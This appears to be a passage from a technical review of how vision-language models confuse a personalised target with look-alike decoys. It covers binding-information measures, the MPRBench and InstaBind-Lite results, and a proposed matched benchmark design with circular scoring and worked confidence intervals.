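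I(O; Z | F) is therefore the information the representation contains about the objects beyond the list of features. Suppose a picture shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. Both pictures have the same F, so knowing the features leaves one bit of uncertainty about which picture it is. The binding information is 1 bit if Z is enough to identify the picture and 0 if Z only lists the features. If Z always makes one picture 90% likely and the other 10% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the binding information is 0.53 bits.

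Huang and colleagues estimated this quantity by training small networks to read the objects and features from the vectors of DINOv2-Large, an image encoder. The pictures contained 18 coloured shapes. A single vector summarising the whole image held 42.4% of the possible binding information, while the separate vectors for the parts of the image held 94.1%. VLMs usually pass the separate vectors to the language model, so an encoder like this one would give the language model nearly all the information it needs to match colours with shapes.

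Huang and colleagues point out that a network trained to extract this information may find patterns that the VLM's language model doesn't use. They also prove that later processing can't restore binding information that the encoder has lost. Such losses may occur when objects hide one another. With a more compressed representation of the image, the share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as a lower camera angle made more objects overlap.

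### Borrowed colours in real photographs

Most of these experiments use simple synthetic shapes. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, instead collected 524 photos with groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people. They wrote 9,580 questions, including "What color is the leftmost car?", and checked whether each wrong answer matched another object in the group. The table shows four of the seven models:

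| Model | Accuracy | Answers that fit another object | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 50.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 56.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 74.5% |

The two strongest models had similar accuracy, but Gemini gave far fewer answers that fit another object. Accuracy alone would have hidden this difference.

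Across the seven models, 77% to 85% of these answers came from an object next to the target. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. But most groups have only three objects, so even a wrong object chosen at random would often be next to the target. In a row of n objects, the probability is 2/n, which gives about 60% over all the groups in the benchmark for questions about the colour of one object. Neighbours are therefore overrepresented by only around 20 points.

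The study's results also don't show whether a model picked the wrong object or mixed up the features of two objects. Xu and colleagues call every answer that fits another object "misbinding", but a model that mistook the second car for the leftmost one would give the same answer as a model that found the leftmost car but reported the second car's colour. Cropping the photo around the target helped only some models. Even those improvements don't show which failure occurred, because removing the neighbouring objects prevents both.

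### What each error predicts for the doll

A binding error and a mistaken target both lead to "SONY" when the question is about the brand of the sks. They predict different answers to other questions about the same picture:

| Question about the sks | Binding error | Mistaken target |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Where the doll is | Where the box is |
| What kind of thing is it? | A doll | A box |
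| What colour is it? | Usually pink | The colour of the box |
| What brand is it? | SONY | SONY |

A model that has mistaken the box for the target describes the box consistently, whereas a binding error produces a mixture of the two objects, such as a pink SONY doll. A mixed description is evidence against a stable misidentification, but it doesn't prove a binding error, because the model could also have accepted the false premise or turned to the box only when asked about a brand.

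Asking the model to point to the doll before answering should also affect the two errors differently. If the model has found the doll but attributes the box's brand to it, giving the doll's coordinates first may help it keep the two objects' features separate. If it has mistaken the box for the doll, it will give the box's coordinates and still answer "SONY".

The binding experiments give little reason to expect a binding error in this picture. Errors increased when many objects shared features, but the doll and the box are only two objects and have little in common. A model would be more likely to mix up the features of two pink dolls side by side. However, the experiments mostly tested colour and shape, which every object has. They didn't test whether a model is more likely to transfer a trait, such as a brand, from one object to another that has none.

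These experiments also used ordinary words for the target, such as "green L" or "leftmost car". To find the sks, a model has to compare the picture with the reference images instead. This makes the first step, finding the target, harder than it was in these experiments, and a model that fails at it picks the wrong object.

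## Telling misidentification from other errors: MPRBench and a matched test design

A single answer of "SONY" doesn't show whether a model mistook the box for the doll. In MPRBench, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, the wrong options match different kinds of error, so the option a model picks is a clue to what went wrong. A set of matched questions about the same picture can narrow the cause further.

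### People and objects among look-alikes

MPRBench has 1,667 multiple-choice questions about 69 people and 50 objects. For each target, the model receives reference images and a written profile with invented details such as favourite foods, habits and past events. The test pictures usually show the target in a cluttered scene with similar people or objects. Such pictures are hard to find, and Kim and colleagues kept 120 of the about 4,000 images they inspected from one dataset. They also kept 579 of 3,117 pictures made by an image generator.

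Of the questions, 766 need only the pictures, 437 need only the profile and 464 need both. These are some of the results:

| Model | All questions | Questions that need only the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA, with the profile in its prompt | 48.2% | 60.2% |
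| Yo'LLaVA | 33.5% | 39.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The overall score is a poor measure of identification because more than a quarter of the questions don't require the model to use an image. GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini by seven points overall but by less than half a point on the picture questions.

Yo'LLaVA did worse than the prompted LLaVA, although both use the same 13-billion-parameter model and only Yo'LLaVA trains on each target. The gap was widest on questions about how a target's appearance has changed, where Yo'LLaVA scored 42.3% and LLaVA 90.2%. LLaVA had access to the reference image, while Yo'LLaVA relied on a few learned tokens, which Kim and colleagues suspect can't hold enough visual detail.

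Step-by-step reasoning helped little on the picture questions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.2% overall, against 56.7% for the ordinary version, but gained only 2.2 points on those questions. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' main difficulty is finding the target. But other visual weaknesses would produce the same pattern. The spatial questions, for example, require judging left and right from the target's point of view, which is hard even for a model that has found the right person.

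### What a wrong option reveals

Kim and colleagues designed the wrong options around three errors: reasoning about the wrong person or object, relying on common sense instead of the profile, and using details from the profile that don't apply.

One published question asks which item a man called Ivor is most likely to select next. His profile lists roast chicken and treacle tart as favourites and Brussels sprouts as a food he dislikes. The instructions for generating such questions place the target between a favourite and a disliked item, while a second person reaches for something neutral. The options then work as follows:

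| Option | Role in the plan | Error it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mashed potatoes | The neutral item, which the second person is reaching for | Taking the second person for Ivor |
| Treacle tart | A favourite that is not in the scene | Using the profile without checking the picture |
| Brussels sprouts | A disliked item in the scene | Ignoring the profile |
| Roast chicken | A favourite in the scene | None, since this is the right answer |

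This is more informative than a count of errors, but the option a model chooses doesn't reliably show which error it made. Under the instructions, the second person's movement should also draw attention to the neutral item, so a model that correctly identifies Ivor could choose the potatoes because someone's hand is moving towards them. Misidentification can also go undetected, because a model that takes the second person for Ivor, or identifies nobody, can still reach the right answer by comparing the profile with the food on the table.

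Counting questions have a similar weakness. For example, one question is how many people wear the same uniform as a player called Norbert. An answer that matches the number in the other team's uniform could come from mistaking an opponent for Norbert or from miscounting Norbert's team.

Kim and colleagues found that misidentification was the most common error. The significance of this result depends on how often the questions included a misidentification option and how tempting that option was. A model that guessed at random among three wrong options would choose each a third of the time, so even random errors would include many apparent misidentifications. A fairer measure would divide the number of times models chose each kind of option by the number of times it was offered.

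### Marking the target and removing the look-alikes

Two further experiments in the same study give better evidence, because they change the task and measure what happens.

In one, Kim and colleagues took questions about why a person looks or behaves in a certain way, and selected by hand those whose answer could change if a model looked at the wrong person. They gave LLaVA the pictures with and without a bounding box, a rectangle that marks the target. LLaVA did much better with the box, so finding the target was a large part of its difficulty. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of questions, because these were all chosen to depend on identification. A box directs the model to the target's details, so it could prevent binding errors as well.

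In the other experiment, they used an image editor to remove the look-alikes from pictures in one of the prediction tasks. All 12 methods improved, by between 1.5 and 22.2 points. The table shows six of them:

| Model | With look-alikes | Look-alikes removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.7% | 90.5% |
| LLaVA, prompted | 68.9% | 82.1% |
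| Yo'LLaVA | 52.4% | 66.3% |

The two columns seem to cover slightly different sets of questions. The percentages fit 103 questions with look-alikes and 95 without, probably because Kim and colleagues discarded edited pictures with visible flaws. This matters most for the best models. GPT-5 made 12 errors before the editing and 4 after it, so if it had got all eight missing questions wrong, the editing made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 17 errors to 3. Even if it had got all eight wrong, it would have made nine errors on the other 95 before the editing, so the look-alikes did mislead it.

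The editing also made the scenes simpler. Removing a chair or a lamp from the same pictures would have shown how much of the gain came from this simplification.

#### Knowing the target may not be enough

Irrelevant material can cause errors even when a model has identified the relevant part of the input. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, added up to five irrelevant pictures to questions about a single picture. With five, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 13.1 points. Telling the model which picture the question was about recovered only 2.3 of those points, whereas removing the other pictures after it had chosen the right one restored its full accuracy.

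The model usually chose the right picture, and did so 99.4% of the time on questions about object size. Yet the share of questions it answered correctly in every order of the options fell from 70.7% to 36.4%.

Huynh and colleagues traced part of the interference to the model's middle layers, where the vectors for the question's words take in information from all the pictures. When they blocked information from the irrelevant pictures from reaching those vectors in these layers, the model corrected 47% of the failures and lost only 5% of its right answers.

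Separate pictures are easier to keep apart than objects in one scene, so these figures don't apply to the doll and the box. But they show that an error caused by a decoy need not be a misidentification, so a test has to measure the two separately.

### Four questions about one picture

The closest existing test is PVFH-Bench, in which Wang and colleagues ask four matched questions about each photo. But its questions use ordinary names, and the ones about position or size always name something absent. A matched test of personal targets could use these four versions. The example assumes the earphone box is black. Every question has four options, including "none of the above".

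| Version | Question | Right answer | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own trait | What colour is the sks? | Pink | Always rejecting the listed options, or failing to find the doll |
| Confusing question | What is the brand of the sks? | None of the above | Nothing by itself |
| Decoy masked | The same question, with the box covered | None of the above | Errors that occur without the decoy |
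| Decoy by its ordinary name | What is the brand of the earphone box? | SONY | Failing to see the box or read its logo |

The options for the colour question should include black. A model that answers "black" has probably mistaken the box for the doll, although a binding error could lead to the same answer. Asking where the sks is would help distinguish the two errors.

A model can answer "SONY" to the confusing question for any of four reasons: misidentification, a binding error, a false premise or reluctance to choose "none of the above". Covering the box rules out the first two, because the model can no longer mistake the box for the doll or attribute the box's brand to the doll. It can still assume that the doll has a brand, or avoid "none of the above".

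Both these errors may be more likely when the box is visible. The difference between the visible and masked versions therefore measures the whole effect of the decoy, of which misidentification is only one part.

When the question calls the box by its ordinary name, none of the four routes should lead to an error, because the premise is true, the right answer is listed and the model doesn't need to recognise the sks. This version also catches a model that takes the box for the doll but can't read the logo, and so might choose "none of the above" and appear to pass the confusing question.

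#### Scoring complete sets

Each question should appear with its options in every rotation, as in MM-UPD. Huynh and colleagues score this with what they call circular accuracy. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With N questions and K rotations of each,

circular accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₖ).

One wrong answer makes the product zero, so a question counts only if the model gets it right in every rotation. The same multiplication works across the four versions: a picture counts as a complete set only if the model answers all of them correctly. The table shows what some simple ways of answering would score, with each question asked once:

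| Way of answering | Own trait | Confusing | Masked | Decoy named | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none of the above" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Never "none of the above", otherwise perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Takes the box for the doll whenever it is visible, otherwise perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

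A model that always answers "none of the above" would get full marks on Confusion VQA but scores zero here. But the complete-set score doesn't show which error a model made. The last two rows of the table have very different separate scores but nearly the same value in the final column, so a report on a model should include all five numbers.

#### Swapping the target and the decoy

A model could still learn from similar questions to answer "none of the above" whenever it is asked about "the brand of the sks". The remedy is to give the model reference images of the box under the name "sks" and ask the same question about the same picture, so that the right answer becomes "SONY".

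Only the reference images differ between the two versions. A model that relies only on the wording or the test picture can't consistently get both right, because it has no basis for changing its answer, and giving the same answer twice gets at most one right. The swap also produces confusing questions whose answer is on the list, which Bai and colleagues' test lacks.

#### Covering the decoy without spoiling the picture

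Masking can introduce errors of its own because the context may still suggest the missing object, for example if a pair of earphones lies next to the gap. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a check for this problem in which one object is removed from each photo, the gap is filled with background, and the model is tested to see whether it still detects the object. The same check would work here by asking the model whether the masked picture contains an earphone box and discarding the picture if the answer is yes.

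The edit may also damage the target. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), which added objects to pictures, rejected edited pictures in which the target had disappeared, a new object covered it, or text identified it. These rules also suit masked pictures, and a person can apply them without knowing how any model answered.

Even a neutral patch may affect a model's answers. When Huynh and colleagues replaced five irrelevant pictures with black ones of the same size, average accuracy across their three models still fell by 3.2 points, compared with 13.3 for the real pictures. A matched test should therefore include a control picture with a patch of the same size that covers some background and leaves the box visible. If that patch changes the answers, part of the apparent decoy effect comes from covering part of the picture.

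### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers the confusing question about each of 100 pictures. It gets 45 wrong with the decoy visible and 25 wrong with the decoy masked (all numbers in this example are invented). The decoy then accounts for the 20-point difference. The remaining 25 errors must have another cause, such as a false premise or reluctance to choose "none of the above".

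Because both versions use the same pictures, the results also show how individual answers changed:

| | Right with decoy masked | Wrong with decoy masked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with decoy visible | 51 | 4 | 55 |
| Wrong with decoy visible | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Let n be the number of pictures, b the number that the model gets wrong only when the decoy is visible, and c the number that it gets wrong only when the decoy is masked. Then

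difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Here the difference is (24 − 4) / 100, or 20 points, and the standard error is √24 / 100, or 4.9 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

| Pictures | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 10.4 to 29.6 points |
| 1,000, with the same proportions | 20 points | 17.0 to 23.0 points |

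A hundred pictures are enough to show that the decoy has an effect, but they leave its size very uncertain. A test with 258 pictures, as in PVFH-Bench, would have a margin of about six points either way. Matching also reduces the uncertainty. If the visible and masked versions used different sets of 100 pictures, the interval would run from about 7 to 33 points.

These intervals assume that the pictures are independent. If the 1,000 pictures show only 100 targets, ten times each, a model that has trouble with one doll may fail on all ten pictures of it, and the true uncertainty is larger. Researchers should then calculate the interval by resampling whole targets.

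#### How many of the errors are misidentifications?

The difference of 20 points is not the share of pictures in which the decoy misled the model. The decoy may also have misled it in pictures that it would have got wrong anyway. Suppose that the decoy misleads the model in a share m of pictures, always causing an error, and that elsewhere the model errs at the same rate as with the decoy masked. Then

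0.45 = m + (1 − m) × 0.25,

so m is about 0.27. On this assumption, the decoy misleads the model in 27 pictures out of 100, including about seven that it would have got wrong in any case.

The colour question can help to sort the errors. For example, the model might call the sks black in 10 of the 24 pictures that it got wrong only when the decoy was visible, and pink in the other 14. The 10 black answers fit a model that has consistently mistaken the box for the doll. In the other 14 pictures, the model apparently found the doll when asked about colour, which counts against a stable misidentification.

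So only 10 of the original 45 errors would be good evidence of the failure that Bai and colleagues describe. A reader could not have known this from the 55% score on the confusing question alone.

### Why a good score is not general robustness

A model that got every complete set right would have shown only that it handles this kind of decoy in this kind of question. A good result on one test can carry over poorly to another. The method in *MC-LLaVA* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) teaches a VLM several targets at once. It answered 89.0% of the multiple-choice questions about pictures correctly on the paper's own test, but on MPRBench it scored 48.4% on the picture questions and 41.3% overall, less than the prompted LLaVA. MPRBench requires more reasoning, which explains some of the drop. The earlier test also required less identification, since LLaVA got 80.6% of that test's single-target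 questions right without any information about the targets.

The choice of decoys can raise or lower the score. Kim and colleagues searched for crowded pictures with look-alikes, and Wang and colleagues kept the most confusable pair of objects they could find for each photo. Error rates on such pictures should be higher than in everyday use. But under the instructions for MPRBench's generated pictures, the second person "is NOT a twin" and must have a clearly different face. A user's brother or a second cup from the same set could be a harder decoy than any of these.

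Models that help write a test may influence its results. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many of MPRBench's profiles and questions, a related Gemini model generated pictures for it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then tied for first place. There is little sign that the generated pictures favored Gemini 2.5 Pro. On tasks with both generated and natural pictures, it scored 2.7 points higher on the generated ones, while GPT-5 scored 4.7 points higher and GPT-4o 8.9. A bias in which confusions the test covers would be harder to detect. A model that writes questions can only include confusions it can come up with, and people checking the questions may not notice what is missing.

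A test with fixed answer options doesn't cover open-ended requests, such as asking an assistant to describe a photo, where the model may name the wrong cup without any prompting. Users may also teach a model many targets, and a test with one target at a time would miss the effect of adding similar ones. When Kim and colleagues added the reference images and profiles of four similar people or objects, GPT-5's overall score fell from 83.1% to 79.9% and GPT-4o's from 69.4% to 60.5%.

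Another concern is that a model may have seen the pictures or learned the pattern of the questions during training. An and colleagues took their pictures from films and gave the characters new names, so that a model couldn't use what it knew about a famous name. In their example, LLaVA might recognise Hermione but no longer did so once the question called her Anna. But renaming doesn't remove visual familiarity. A model that has seen an actress in thousands of training pictures may distinguish her from others more easily than it could distinguish a user's sister. New photographs of privately owned objects would be a better test, as long as the test's makers kept some unpublished.

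#### Twins

Some targets are hard for people to tell apart too. An and colleagues show a picture of two nearly identical people and ask whether one of them is on the left or the right. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 and the researchers' own model all chose the left. The researchers use the example to illustrate a limit of current models, and say that people often fail to distinguish such pairs. They don't report a human score, and a single question with two options can't show how often the models would fail.

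If the pictures of the twins show no visible difference between them, a wrong answer isn't evidence of a shortcut, because looking more carefully wouldn't have revealed the right one. The best response would be to say that the twins look the same, but a choice between left and right doesn't allow that. A test should therefore include people's answers to the same questions, given the same reference images. Pictures that people also get wrong should go in a separate group, where a model can earn credit for expressing doubt.

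### How far the results reach the newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published results on confusing questions, or on personal targets beside a decoy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performers in MPRBench, date from 2025. Wang and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model on PVFH-Bench. Ogata and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon on invented animals, but didn't ask the models to pick out a target from other objects in a scene.

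The closest broad evidence comes from *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), which compared six leading models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can pick out a personal target among look-alikes, but they cover two relevant abilities. Fine-grained discrimination means telling apart things that differ only in small details, and visual grounding means locating what a description refers to.

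| Model | Fine-grained discrimination | Visual grounding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 93.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 77.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 75.6 | 87.7 |
| Fable 5 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.0 | 77.4 |
| People | 96.5 | 96.2 |

GPT-6 Astra nearly matches people at finding what a description refers to, but trails them by more at telling similar things apart. If the same holds for personal targets, it should rarely confuse a doll with an earphone box but might still confuse two similar dolls. This is a guess based on related abilities, and neither score measures how the model responds to a false premise or to a list of options without the right answer.

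The matched test would be practical to run on such models. With 1,000 pictures, four versions and four orders of the options, it would need 16,000 short answers from each model. The swapped reference images would add 4,000.
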